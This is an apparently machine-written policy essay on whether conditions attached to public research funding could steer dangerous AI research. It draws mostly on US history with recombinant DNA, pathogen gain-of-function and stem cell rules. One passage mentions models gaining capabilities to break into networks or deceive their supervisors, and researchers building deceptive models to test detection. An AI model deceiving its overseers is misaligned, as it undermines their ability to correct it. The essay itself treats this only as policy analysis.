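# Can conditions on public funding steer dangerous AI research?

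## Restricting research through money instead of law

A funding condition is a requirement that a recipient must meet to get or keep public money or another public resource, such as time on a government computer. For about fifty years, governments have used these conditions to discourage research they considered dangerous or wrong without making it illegal. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States, where conditions have covered research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), pathogens, human embryos, gun injuries and cryptography. Some AI research now raises similar worries, and governments support part of it through grants and public computers. It is uncertain whether conditions on that support could steer the field, because private companies pay for most frontier work.

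### Conditions and bans

A statutory ban would forbid everyone in the country from doing the research, whoever pays for it, while a funding condition applies only to those who agree to it. US courts treat such a condition much like a clause in a contract. *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), a legal survey by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, describes how the Supreme Court applied that comparison literally in *Landor v. Louisiana* (2026). A prisoner had sued two prison officials for damages under a religious-freedom law tied to federal funds. The Court held that the officials did not have to pay, because their employer had agreed to the funding terms but they had not. By the same logic, a grant agreement binds the university that signs it but not a company that never applied.

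The penalties also differ. Someone who breaks a ban may face a fine or prison, whereas someone who breaks a funding condition usually just loses the money. The agency may first give the recipient a chance to correct the violation, or it may go further and reclaim money already paid or bar the recipient from future awards. These penalties matter most to recipients that need the money, so a university laboratory that depends on federal grants has a great deal to lose, while a company with its own revenue may have nothing at stake.

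Only a legislature can pass or repeal a ban, but many funding conditions are set in rules below the statute. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the sources of authority over a US grant: the statute that created the program, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the grant agreement. The executive can often rewrite everything below the statute by itself, as George W. Bush did in 2001 when he limited federal funding for stem cell research. It still needs authority delegated by Congress, which can also intervene.

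In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets common rules for grants, proposed with 41 other agencies that political appointees check awards against the president's priorities. The proposal would also let agencies end any grant when they judged that doing so served their own interest. Ngun (2026), an advocate for research funding, writes in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that Congress paused the rule through a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, but that several agencies have begun to adopt parts of it anyway. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, has for now dropped its plan to adopt similar changes, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. If one administration added AI safety conditions to grant terms without a vote,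 the next could remove them the same way.

Refusing to fund research does not outlaw it, though people often call such refusals bans in public argument. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but according to its first footnote, stopping all such work in the country would take further legislation.

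### The forms a condition can take

The bluntest approach is to ban public funding for a certain kind of research but leave it legal if somebody else pays. In 1994, for example, Bill Clinton ordered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, not to pay for creating human embryos for research. The agency's expert panel had recommended allowing such funding in some circumstances.

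A government can also restrict research by suspending its funding temporarily. *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, describes an early case. In 1974 Congress suspended federal funding for clinical research on living human fetuses, except research meant to save the fetus, and asked a national commission to draw up guidelines. The commission reported in 1975, and the suspension ended.

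Prior review allows funding once a designated body has examined the project. On the same commission's advice, the health department set up an Ethics Advisory Board and required its opinion on every proposal for research on in vitro fertilization. The Board's charter expired in 1980 and nobody renewed it, but the rule requiring its opinion remained. As a result, no proposal could be funded for thirteen years, until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. A review requirement can therefore become a ban if nobody maintains the reviewing body.

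Other conditions require safeguards in how the recipient carries out a project, without restricting which project it chooses. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of how US agencies govern AI through grants, describes a federal program that paid for laser-made maps of building interiors and expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and notify the occupants.

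Any of these conditions may be project-level, covering only the work that public money pays for, or institution-wide, covering all work of a given kind at the institution, including privately funded work. The US rules on recombinant DNA are institution-wide. A university that takes NIH money for such research must apply them in every laboratory that does it.

Finally, Congress can attach a condition to a spending bill as a rider. The best-known example in research is the Dickey Amendment on embryos, named after Representative Jay Dickey, which begins "None of the funds made available in this Act may be used for" and goes on to list the creation of human embryos for research and research in which embryos are destroyed. Because the wording covers only the money in that one act, Congress has had to renew it every year since 1996. (Dickey also gave his name to a rider on gun research from the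 same year, which is a separate provision.)

### From notice to audit

A US agency normally begins a research grant by publishing a notice of funding opportunity, which sets out the program's purpose, who may apply, how the agency will judge applications and what restrictions apply. Applicants submit a proposal, a budget and signed assurances that they comply with federal law, as the CDC's *Life Cycle Overview* describes. Reviewers score the proposals and agency staff examine the budgets. The winner then accepts the award terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025) sorts these into terms common to all federal grants, terms particular to the program and terms written for one recipient, such as a requirement that a risky grantee show acceptable results before starting the next phase. During the project, the recipient files financial and progress reports,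 and auditors check the accounts of larger recipients. The agency can set a condition in the notice, the assurances or the award terms. The two sides can also agree on new conditions later, when the agency releases another year's money for a long project.

Agencies can rarely impose new rules on a grant that is already running, so they have to foresee problems. Bateyko and Levy describe a 2023 program through which the US housing department paid for security cameras in public housing to reduce crime. Some housing officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants and collect evidence for evictions. When members of Congress demanded action, the department answered that nobody had broken a rule, since the grant terms did not mention such uses. It could only ban automated surveillance in future grants.

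### What "dangerous AI research" could mean

That kind of foresight is harder when people disagree about what the danger is. Dangerous AI research has no settled definition, and the main proposed definitions would cover quite different people.

One candidate for restriction is work that gives a model hazardous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving its supervisors. It is the closest AI equivalent of gain-of-function research, the biological work that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and it is difficult to restrict for the same reason, because defenders need some of it too. A model trained to find software flaws so that engineers can fix them would also be useful to an attacker. Researchers who train a model to deceive, to test ways of catching deception, have made a deceptive model. A funder would also have to predict what a model will be able to do,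 which developers often learn only after training it.

A definition based on scale needs less guesswork. It would cover large training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data) by developers that lack adequate safeguards, such as tests for hazardous capabilities or protection against theft of the finished model. Officials can estimate a run's computing power before it begins. But the largest runs take place at companies that do not depend on grants, so even a clear and sensible condition of this kind might apply to almost nobody.

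A definition by subject could single out AI models for designing biological agents. University groups do a good deal of this work, so a grant condition would have a real effect on it. US policy has mostly not restricted it so far. The July 2026 policy covers proposals to make a dangerous agent in the laboratory, even if a computer produced the design, but purely computational design remains eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

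The choice among these definitions determines whom a condition binds, who is qualified to apply it and how easily researchers can avoid it. Small differences in wording also matter. The Dickey Amendment bars money for research "in which" embryos are destroyed. In 1999 the health department's top lawyer argued that the government could therefore fund research on stem cells as long as private money had paid for destroying the embryos. A rule against funding the *training* of a hazardous AI model would have the same gap, since a grant could still pay for experiments on a model someone else had trained.

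### Why governments choose money

Governments restrict research through funding conditions instead of law partly because it is faster. An agency that already has the authority can write a condition without waiting for a legislature to agree on a new offense. Conditions also appeal when nobody knows how serious a risk is, because a pause or a review looks easier to undo than a ban. The 1974 moratorium supports this, although the history of the Ethics Advisory Board suggests that someone must have a duty to end a temporary arrangement.

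Funding restrictions also offer a way out of political deadlock. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that most opponents of embryo research did not press for a national ban, even though many of them saw the research as a form of homicide. Defenders of the Dickey Amendment argued that, in return, researchers should do without federal funds. Under this compromise, Congress never had to decide the moral status of the embryo.

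That compromise rests on an idea about what public funding means. According to the Council, a government that pays for an activity also endorses it in the name of the whole country, so citizens who think the activity wrong have a grievance they would not have if a private company paid. The Council also recorded the obvious objection that people under majority rule pay for many things they abhor, including wars. Berkowitz (2004), in *The Meaning of Federal Funding*, an appendix to the Council's report, defended the refusal to pay on more general grounds. He argued that nobody has a constitutional right to a research grant and that a government may disapprove of an activity without having to outlaw it, as it does with smoking.

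This seems right as a legal matter, but the line is less firm in practice. Berkowitz himself granted that medical research depends so heavily on federal money that withholding it "looks and feels" like an intrusion and prompts accusations of outright prohibition. Refusing to fund research can come close to banning it when the government is the main funder, but may have little effect when private money is plentiful. Frontier AI is much closer to the second case.

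A government that withholds funding also gives up some influence over how research is done. The Council noted that institutions with federal grants tend to follow federal standards in all their work, including privately funded work. Some people therefore favor funding contested research to bring researchers under common rules on ethics and safety. A government that mainly wants safeguards in AI laboratories might do better to offer conditional funding than to withhold it.

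### Safety motives and moral motives

What counts as success depends on the reason for the restriction. If the aim is to keep taxpayers from taking part in something wrong, the restriction succeeds once the public money stops, even if a private foundation pays for the same experiments the next day. The Council pointed out, though, that people who give embryos the same standing as children may find a mere refusal to pay deeply unsatisfying. If the aim is safety, the restriction succeeds only if it reduces the amount of dangerous work or makes the work safer, because a virus that escapes from a privately funded laboratory is no less infectious. Displacement, where restricted work continues with other money or in another place, is therefore tolerable under many moral restrictions but a failure under a safety restriction.

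Moral restrictions can also be defined more precisely than restrictions based on risk. Under the 2001 stem cell policy, eligibility for federal funding depended largely on when a stem cell line was created, whereas risk comes in degrees and somebody has to judge it case by case.

For AI policy, past funding restrictions imposed for moral reasons are useful evidence of how researchers, institutions and private funders behave when public money disappears, but much weaker evidence of whether a restriction makes anyone safer. Of the cases below, the restrictions on recombinant DNA and pathogen research were mainly about safety, and those on stem cell research were mainly about morals. The gun research rider came out of a political fight over gun control, and the cryptography dispute came out of national security concerns.

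| Field | Years | Form of condition | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Since 1976 | Required safeguards and prior review, institution-wide | Institutions with NIH money for such research |
| Pathogen research | Since 2012 | Prior review, pauses and, from 2026, a funding prohibition | Recipients of federal life-sciences money |
| Human embryonic stem cells | 2001–2009 | Funding prohibition for cell lines created after August 9, 2001 | Researchers using federal money, for that work only |
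| Firearm injuries | Since 1996 | Rider against using funds to advocate or promote gun control | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its grantees; later also NIH |
| Cryptography | Late 1970s to early 1980s | Review of grant proposals and of papers before publication, partly voluntary | Academic cryptographers, chiefly those with NSF grants |

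## How far a condition reaches: the recombinant DNA rules

The US rules on recombinant DNA grew out of a request from scientists. In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, so that a bacterium could carry and copy a gene from a toad or a fruit fly. Some worried that this might enable a harmless laboratory bacterium to cause disease. In 1971 a colleague urged Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, not to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria, and Berg dropped the experiment, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 history for a federal bioethics commission. In 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy chose Berg to lead a committee.

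In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better, asked NIH to appoint an advisory group to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. About 150 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), they agreed that the work could resume if the containment for each type of experiment matched its possible hazard, though they judged some experiments too dangerous to do. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met as soon as Asilomar ended and adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Cook-Deegan knew of no scientist who had broken the moratorium.

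NIH issued its Guidelines on June 23, 1976, and they were stricter than Asilomar had recommended. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director, could have issued them without consulting the public, but he held an open hearing first. He did not wait for the environmental impact statement that federal law called for. Voluntary restraint had held for roughly two years, and Fredrickson did not expect it to last much longer. As he later explained in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, scientists were losing their commitment to the Asilomar agreements, and some towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves.

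### How the Guidelines worked

The alternatives NIH listed in its environmental statement included refusing to fund any recombinant DNA experiments and leaving the matter to general federal regulation. NIH chose to keep funding such experiments and to attach safeguards.

A researcher first had to classify the experiment, largely by where the DNA came from and what would carry it. Each class required a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. At P2 the laboratory had to restrict access and forbid pipetting by mouth, and at P3 it had to be separate from other work areas. P4 laboratories resembled those that handle the deadliest known pathogens.

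The Guidelines combined this with biological containment, which meant using bacteria and vectors that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. (A vector is the molecule that carries foreign DNA into a cell, often a small ring of DNA called a plasmid.) Researchers could not use a new vector until NIH had certified it. The Guidelines also banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

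The lead scientist on each project had to supervise safety and report problems in writing to NIH and to the university's biosafety committee. These local committees had little power at first because, Fredrickson recalled, scientists did not want colleagues second-guessing their experiments and preferred to deal with NIH. The scientists soon regretted this, because they needed NIH's prior approval for every change to a project in progress, and the office that handled these requests was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed". When NIH revised the rules in 1978, it began handing responsibility back to the institutions.

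As with other funding conditions, the main penalty for a breach was the loss of grant money.

### From the project to the institution

The 1976 NIH guidelines were a project-level condition. They bound only research that NIH supported, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress (Johnson, 1982). Other federal agencies soon agreed to require the same rules of the scientists they funded, but privately funded work could still proceed without following the rules, even in the same laboratory.

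This gap mattered almost at once. In 1977 Herbert Boyer's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), engineered bacteria to make somatostatin, a small human hormone. Nobody had sent NIH the usual safety agreement. Fredrickson was told the reason was that Genentech, a company Boyer had helped found, had paid for the work under a contract.

NIH later closed the gap by making the condition institution-wide. A comparison table from NIH (2026) describes the current Guidelines as a term of award that applies to NIH-supported institutions doing this kind of research. The rules therefore also cover laboratories at those institutions that are funded by a company or foundation. This makes evasion harder, since moving a project to a different account doesn't exempt it. It also gives the university a reason to police scientists who have no federal grant, because their carelessness could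 cost their colleagues money.

For a time, the rules also covered any experiment with molecules made with federal research money. Cook-Deegan notes that this was the case by 1980. It was one reason the rules applied to Martin Cline, a Los Angeles physician who treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA that year.

The federal rules on human subjects also reached privately funded research, but through voluntary promises by universities. The regulations themselves apply to research with federal support, and an institution that wants such support must sign an "assurance" that it will follow them. Many universities used that document to promise that they would apply the same standards to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. Their scientists then had to comply even when they worked overseas with private money. The effect is close to that of the recombinant DNA rules, but a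 university can narrow a promise it extended voluntarily, whereas it cannot opt out of the NIH Guidelines without giving up the grants.

Neither arrangement reaches an institution that takes no relevant federal money. While the government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization, private clinics carried on with income from patients and donors. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the refusal had removed the government's most direct way to influence how the clinics worked.

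### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

The Guidelines did not apply to companies without federal funding, but Johnson reported in 1982 that most of industry had decided to comply, and Cook-Deegan thought that privately funded researchers had generally followed the rules. These accounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Johnson gave no figures and NIH had no power to inspect private laboratories, so outsiders presumably relied on what companies told them. The industry was also tiny at first. Fredrickson wrote that when NIH consulted companies in 1976, it spoke to those doing "what private research of this sort there was at the time".

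In some places the law required compliance. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a moratorium on some recombinant DNA research in 1976. Early the next year it replaced the moratorium with an ordinance that required every laboratory in the city to follow the NIH rules and some additional ones. Several other cities and states passed their own laws. Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the research, with different rules in every town, and companies had the same reason to prefer one national standard.

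Federal legislation was a bigger threat. In 1977 and 1978, by Fredrickson's count, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Some would have stopped it until a risk assessment was complete, and others would have licensed laboratories and scientists. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* warned universities that one such bill would give the government all research plans in the field, even where no federal money was involved. To a company hoping for patents, following the Guidelines must have seemed a small burden by comparison. None of the bills reached a floor vote in either house. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required researchers outside the Guidelines to notify the health department, also failed.

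Fear of Congress cannot fully explain why companies complied. Fredrickson says the legislators' enthusiasm had cooled by 1978, yet Johnson still described industry as compliant in 1982. By then NIH had relaxed the rules so much that they were much easier to follow. Companies that planned to sell a drug also had to consider the Food and Drug Administration. When the revised Guidelines came out in 1978, the health secretary directed that agency and others to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. Liability may have mattered too, because someone injured by an escaped organism could have pointed to a published federal standard that the company had ignored. That seems plausible, but it is an inference from how negligence law works, and there is much less evidence for it than for the threat of legislation.

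Companies could also register projects with NIH voluntarily and ask the RAC to review them. Official approval could reassure nervous neighbors or investors, but companies had to disclose commercial secrets to get it, and Fredrickson admitted that NIH had only a limited ability to protect those secrets. A cautious company could follow the containment rules without telling NIH, but outsiders would have been unable to distinguish it from a company that ignored them.

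The best evidence that the Guidelines reached companies indirectly is the industry's dependence on universities. In the 1970s companies got much of their science from academics who were subject to the Guidelines and needed to keep their grants. But commercial ties also tempted those academics to follow the rules less carefully, as a dispute over insulin later showed.

Compliance also meant less once companies moved from the laboratory to manufacturing. Manufacturing a drug requires large volumes of bacteria, and the early rules were written for small experiments. Work on human insulin, the first recombinant product to reach patients, began before any federal guidelines for large-scale production existed, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

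### The insulin case

In early 1977 scientists at UCSF were racing a Harvard group and others to clone the insulin gene. They wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easier to work with and less likely to pass from one bacterium to another. In mid-January the RAC provisionally approved the plasmid, but the NIH director still had to certify it. The insulin team heard about the approval third-hand, by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for only six months, took the news as permission and started work.

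At a laboratory meeting on February 4, Ullrich and others learned that the plasmid was not yet certified. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and analyzing the ones they had. By early March Ullrich had confirmed that one clone contained the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

William Rutter, who headed the department, then spoke informally by telephone with the deputy director of NIH. The two agreed that the team would destroy the clones and that nobody would make a formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19 and repeated the work with an older plasmid, which NIH certified in April. In May Rutter and a colleague, Howard Goodman, announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard a rumor about the first attempt from a technician that month, but the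 committee did not realize that anyone had broken the rules.

NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently found out only in September, when a reporter for *Science* called about it. After his story appeared, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly under rules that seemed to be slowing a similar group at Harvard. The Senate held a hearing in November. UCSF and NIH both investigated and decided to take no further action.

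Nobody lost a grant over the breach in San Francisco, but a missing form held up funding for Charles Thomas, a scientist at Harvard Medical School. Thomas had helped write the Guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed safety agreement on file for his experiments, and his grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. They concluded that he had followed the safety rules all along and that the paperwork had gone missing.

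More came out in the 1990s, when the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patent. In 1995 a federal trial judge found that the team had knowingly broken the Guidelines by continuing after February 4, and that the data they published had come from the uncertified plasmid. Goodman had been negotiating with Lilly and Genentech that March. Notes from one call to Genentech read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. The university appealed, and some of these facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote.

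Even by the university's own account, the system for detecting violations had failed. It depended on reports from the people who had the most to lose, and a senior NIH official had helped keep the matter quiet. NIH had its own reasons to avoid a scandal, since Congress was considering the bills that spring. Cook-Deegan thought prompt disclosure might have led to a stricter law.

### Was it a success?

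Cook-Deegan nevertheless called the Guidelines a "remarkable success", because they adapted to new knowledge and most scientists respected them. He counted only two known violations, the insulin experiments and Cline's. There may have been others, since one of the two came to light through a journalist.

The absence of accidents is also almost no evidence that containment worked, because the research turned out to pose little danger. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen. The plasmid in the insulin case proved to be one of the safest available, and when Ullrich obeyed the rules and started again, he had to use a less safe one. This doesn't mean NIH was wrong to be careful in 1976, when nobody had good data.

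Another complication is that many of the scientists were willing to be regulated. Leading figures in the field had asked for rules and helped to write them, and many saw that a public breach could bring something worse from Congress. A condition imposed on researchers who thought it pointless might have met much more resistance. Thomas is slight evidence against this, since he thought the rules were pointless and complied anyway. Cook-Deegan suspected that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically dubious.

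The rules soon became much lighter. In January 1980 NIH eased containment for many experiments with the standard *E. coli* strain, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. The biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell wanted to go further and turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a more modest revision that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. So most of the evidence of good compliance comes from either a short period of strict rules, when the field was small, or a long period of lenient ones.

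I count the relaxation partly in the Guidelines' favor. A law might have kept the original restrictions in place for much longer, and Fredrickson deliberately avoided the formal procedures of a regulatory agency so that NIH could respond to new evidence. NIH still responded slowly. By Fredrickson's own account, the Guidelines needed revision within six months, but they contained no procedure for it. The 1978 revision took effect only in January 1979, after lawsuits, hearings and a long review by the health department. It included a procedure for amending or abolishing the rules.

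### The 2026 draft

NIH now proposes to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on August 19, sets out a draft policy for all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards. The current rules depend on technique, so they apply to a harmless bacterium with a spliced gene but not to an unmodified pathogen. The draft would cover natural agents that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins, and prions, wherever the work poses a known or potential risk to human health. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. The draft is separate from the July 2026 policy on high-risk pathogen experiments.

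The new policy would also extend the condition to research done without NIH money at any institution that receives *any* NIH funding. A university with a single NIH grant for a sleep study, for example, would have to apply the biosafety rules to a privately funded virus laboratory across campus.

Some of the other changes address weaknesses that the insulin case exposed. An official authorized to sign for the institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years. Institutions would also have to tell NIH about any failure to get committee approval and post their incident reports on a public website. Publishing the reports should make it harder to settle a violation over the telephone, although somebody at the institution would still have to report it first. In return for these requirements, a biosafety committee could let one member or a small group approve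 several kinds of lower-risk work.

Comments closed on October 19. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled a final policy for the fall, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The requirements would take effect six months after publication, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before June 2027.

Private laboratories at institutions with no NIH funding would remain outside the rules, as they were in 1976. NIH has asked the public how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily. A new federal policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, meant to catch customers seeking dangerous sequences, has the same limit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological risks, calls the system workable for federally funded science and urges Congress to pass a law for everyone else (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone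 else?*).

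## Deciding which projects are too dangerous to fund: pathogen research from 2014 to 2026

Under the recombinant DNA rules, scientists could do almost any experiment if they contained it properly. The US government has since attempted the harder task of identifying individual pathogen projects that are too dangerous to fund at all. Someone has to apply a definition of "too dangerous" to each project at some point before the experiment ends. Between 2014 and 2026 the government tried five different arrangements for doing this.

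The dispute started in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the wide use of the term "gain of function" to those two projects. The term also covers many experiments that aren't dangerous, so a funder that wants to restrict only the dangerous ones has to define them.

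The government began with a 2012 policy that required extra review of federally funded research on 15 named pathogens and toxins if the work also fell into one of seven named types of experiment, such as making a vaccine less effective. The policy targeted "dual use" research, whose results could also help someone make a weapon.

### The 2014 pause

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. On October 17, the White House stopped new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals. SARS and MERS are diseases caused by coronaviruses, and both had led to deadly outbreaks.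 The White House also asked researchers who already had federal or private money for such work to stop voluntarily.

NIH reviewed its grants and initially stopped 21 projects. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let ten of the 21 continue. Several of the exempted projects aimed to develop laboratory animals for testing MERS drugs and vaccines. Even with a definition that named three viruses and two properties, NIH was willing to allow nearly half of the projects that fit it.

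The pause was meant to give the government time to design a better policy. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years.

### Three projects in five years

The health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Its 2017 framework applied to proposals that officials "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death in many of them. It also had to be one that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, so natural strains did not count, however deadly. The framework exempted work to develop vaccines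 or track circulating strains.

Risk review came only after a proposal had earned a good score for scientific merit. Staff at the NIH institute that wanted to fund the proposal then sent it to a committee in the health department if they thought it met the definition. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and advised the institute, which made the final decision.

By early 2023 only three projects had reached the committee, partly because of the narrow definition and the exemptions. The referral process was probably another reason, because the officials who decided what to refer worked for the institute that wanted to fund the research. Referrals became a political issue when critics argued that NIH should have referred EcoHealth Alliance's coronavirus work in Wuhan, and again after an experiment at Boston University.

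It is also possible that scientists proposed very few experiments of this kind. Outsiders could not check this because NIH did not publish the borderline proposals it decided not to refer. The department did not name its reviewers either. The public learned of the first two approvals, both for work on bird flu, from a 2019 news report in *Science*.

By 2022 even people who wanted strict oversight had lost patience with the framework. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues called for a reset of the policy in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (2022). In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the framework gave officials no standard for what they should "reasonably anticipate". Two officials could presumably read the same proposal and reach opposite conclusions. The trade publication BioWorld said the report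 gave the department low marks and that closing all the gaps might take legislation.

The biosecurity board was reviewing the framework at the same time. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that the board's draft recommendations would extend review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. Covid had shown that a virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still cause a global disaster if it spreads easily. In its final recommendations in January 2023, the board also proposed ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine work and surveillance. It found that privately funded research that could start a pandemic goes on largely out of sight, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

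### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that addressed many of these complaints. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), a news summary from a society of clinical pathologists, describes the main change as replacing a short list of pathogens with broad categories. The policy also covered threats to crops and livestock. It would have sent more studies to review. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces a report from *Science*, notes that the policy was still narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

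The policy divided research into two tiers, one for dual-use work on a longer list of agents and the other for experiments that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the policy replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" was vague.

The 2024 policy also changed who first decided whether a project was covered. Under the 2017 framework, staff at the funding institute decided. An NIH notice on the 2024 policy made researchers responsible for assessing whether their work fell into either tier. They understood the experiment but also wanted to do it, and a committee at their university would then check their assessment.

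Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He found it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). COGR, an association that represents universities on federal grant rules, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that needed review and placed heavy new burdens on institutions.

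Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement.

### The suspensions of 2025

The order required agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend such research everywhere else until a new policy was ready. By then, universities had written their plans and procedures for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

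Two days later, NIH relayed the order's definition in its *Implementation Update* (2025). On June 18 it required everyone with an NIH award to search their current work, including unfunded collaborations, for projects that met the definition. NIH also announced that it would not accept requests for exceptions. Researchers therefore lacked the exemptions that had allowed a hasty definition to be corrected case by case in 2014.

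They also had little time. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its scientists until June 25, a week after the notice, to report work that might qualify. It asked them to use a form it had built for the 2024 policy. The Department of Agriculture issued separate guidance to agricultural researchers, according to Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service.

NIH suspended 40 projects. About half of them involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills many people, but specialists do not usually regard it as a likely cause of a sudden epidemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied the immune system's antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

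These choices make more sense as a literal reading of a definition than as an attempt to prevent a pandemic. The definition covered any infectious agent and counted resistance to treatment as a dangerous outcome, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research. When the order came out, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought its wording was vague and broad enough to stop studies with little risk and large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

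### The July 2026 policy

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the White House took more than fourteen months. It approved the final text on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28. The U.S. government argues on a web page that the policy "combines multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard".

The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research has two parts. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

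1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening the body's immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's effect on it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures against it, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that has been eradicated.

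The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product. The release of hazardous information could also qualify.

Research that meets both parts cannot receive federal money. This includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in all known life. Some scientists fear that no immune system could resist them. 虎嗅网 reports that other scientists think a ban is premature. A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. An agency may fund it only after outside review.

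The lead researcher must decide, before applying for a grant, whether the project falls into either category, and must confirm the answer in writing. If the project might qualify, the researcher and an institutional review committee prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution then certifies the application.

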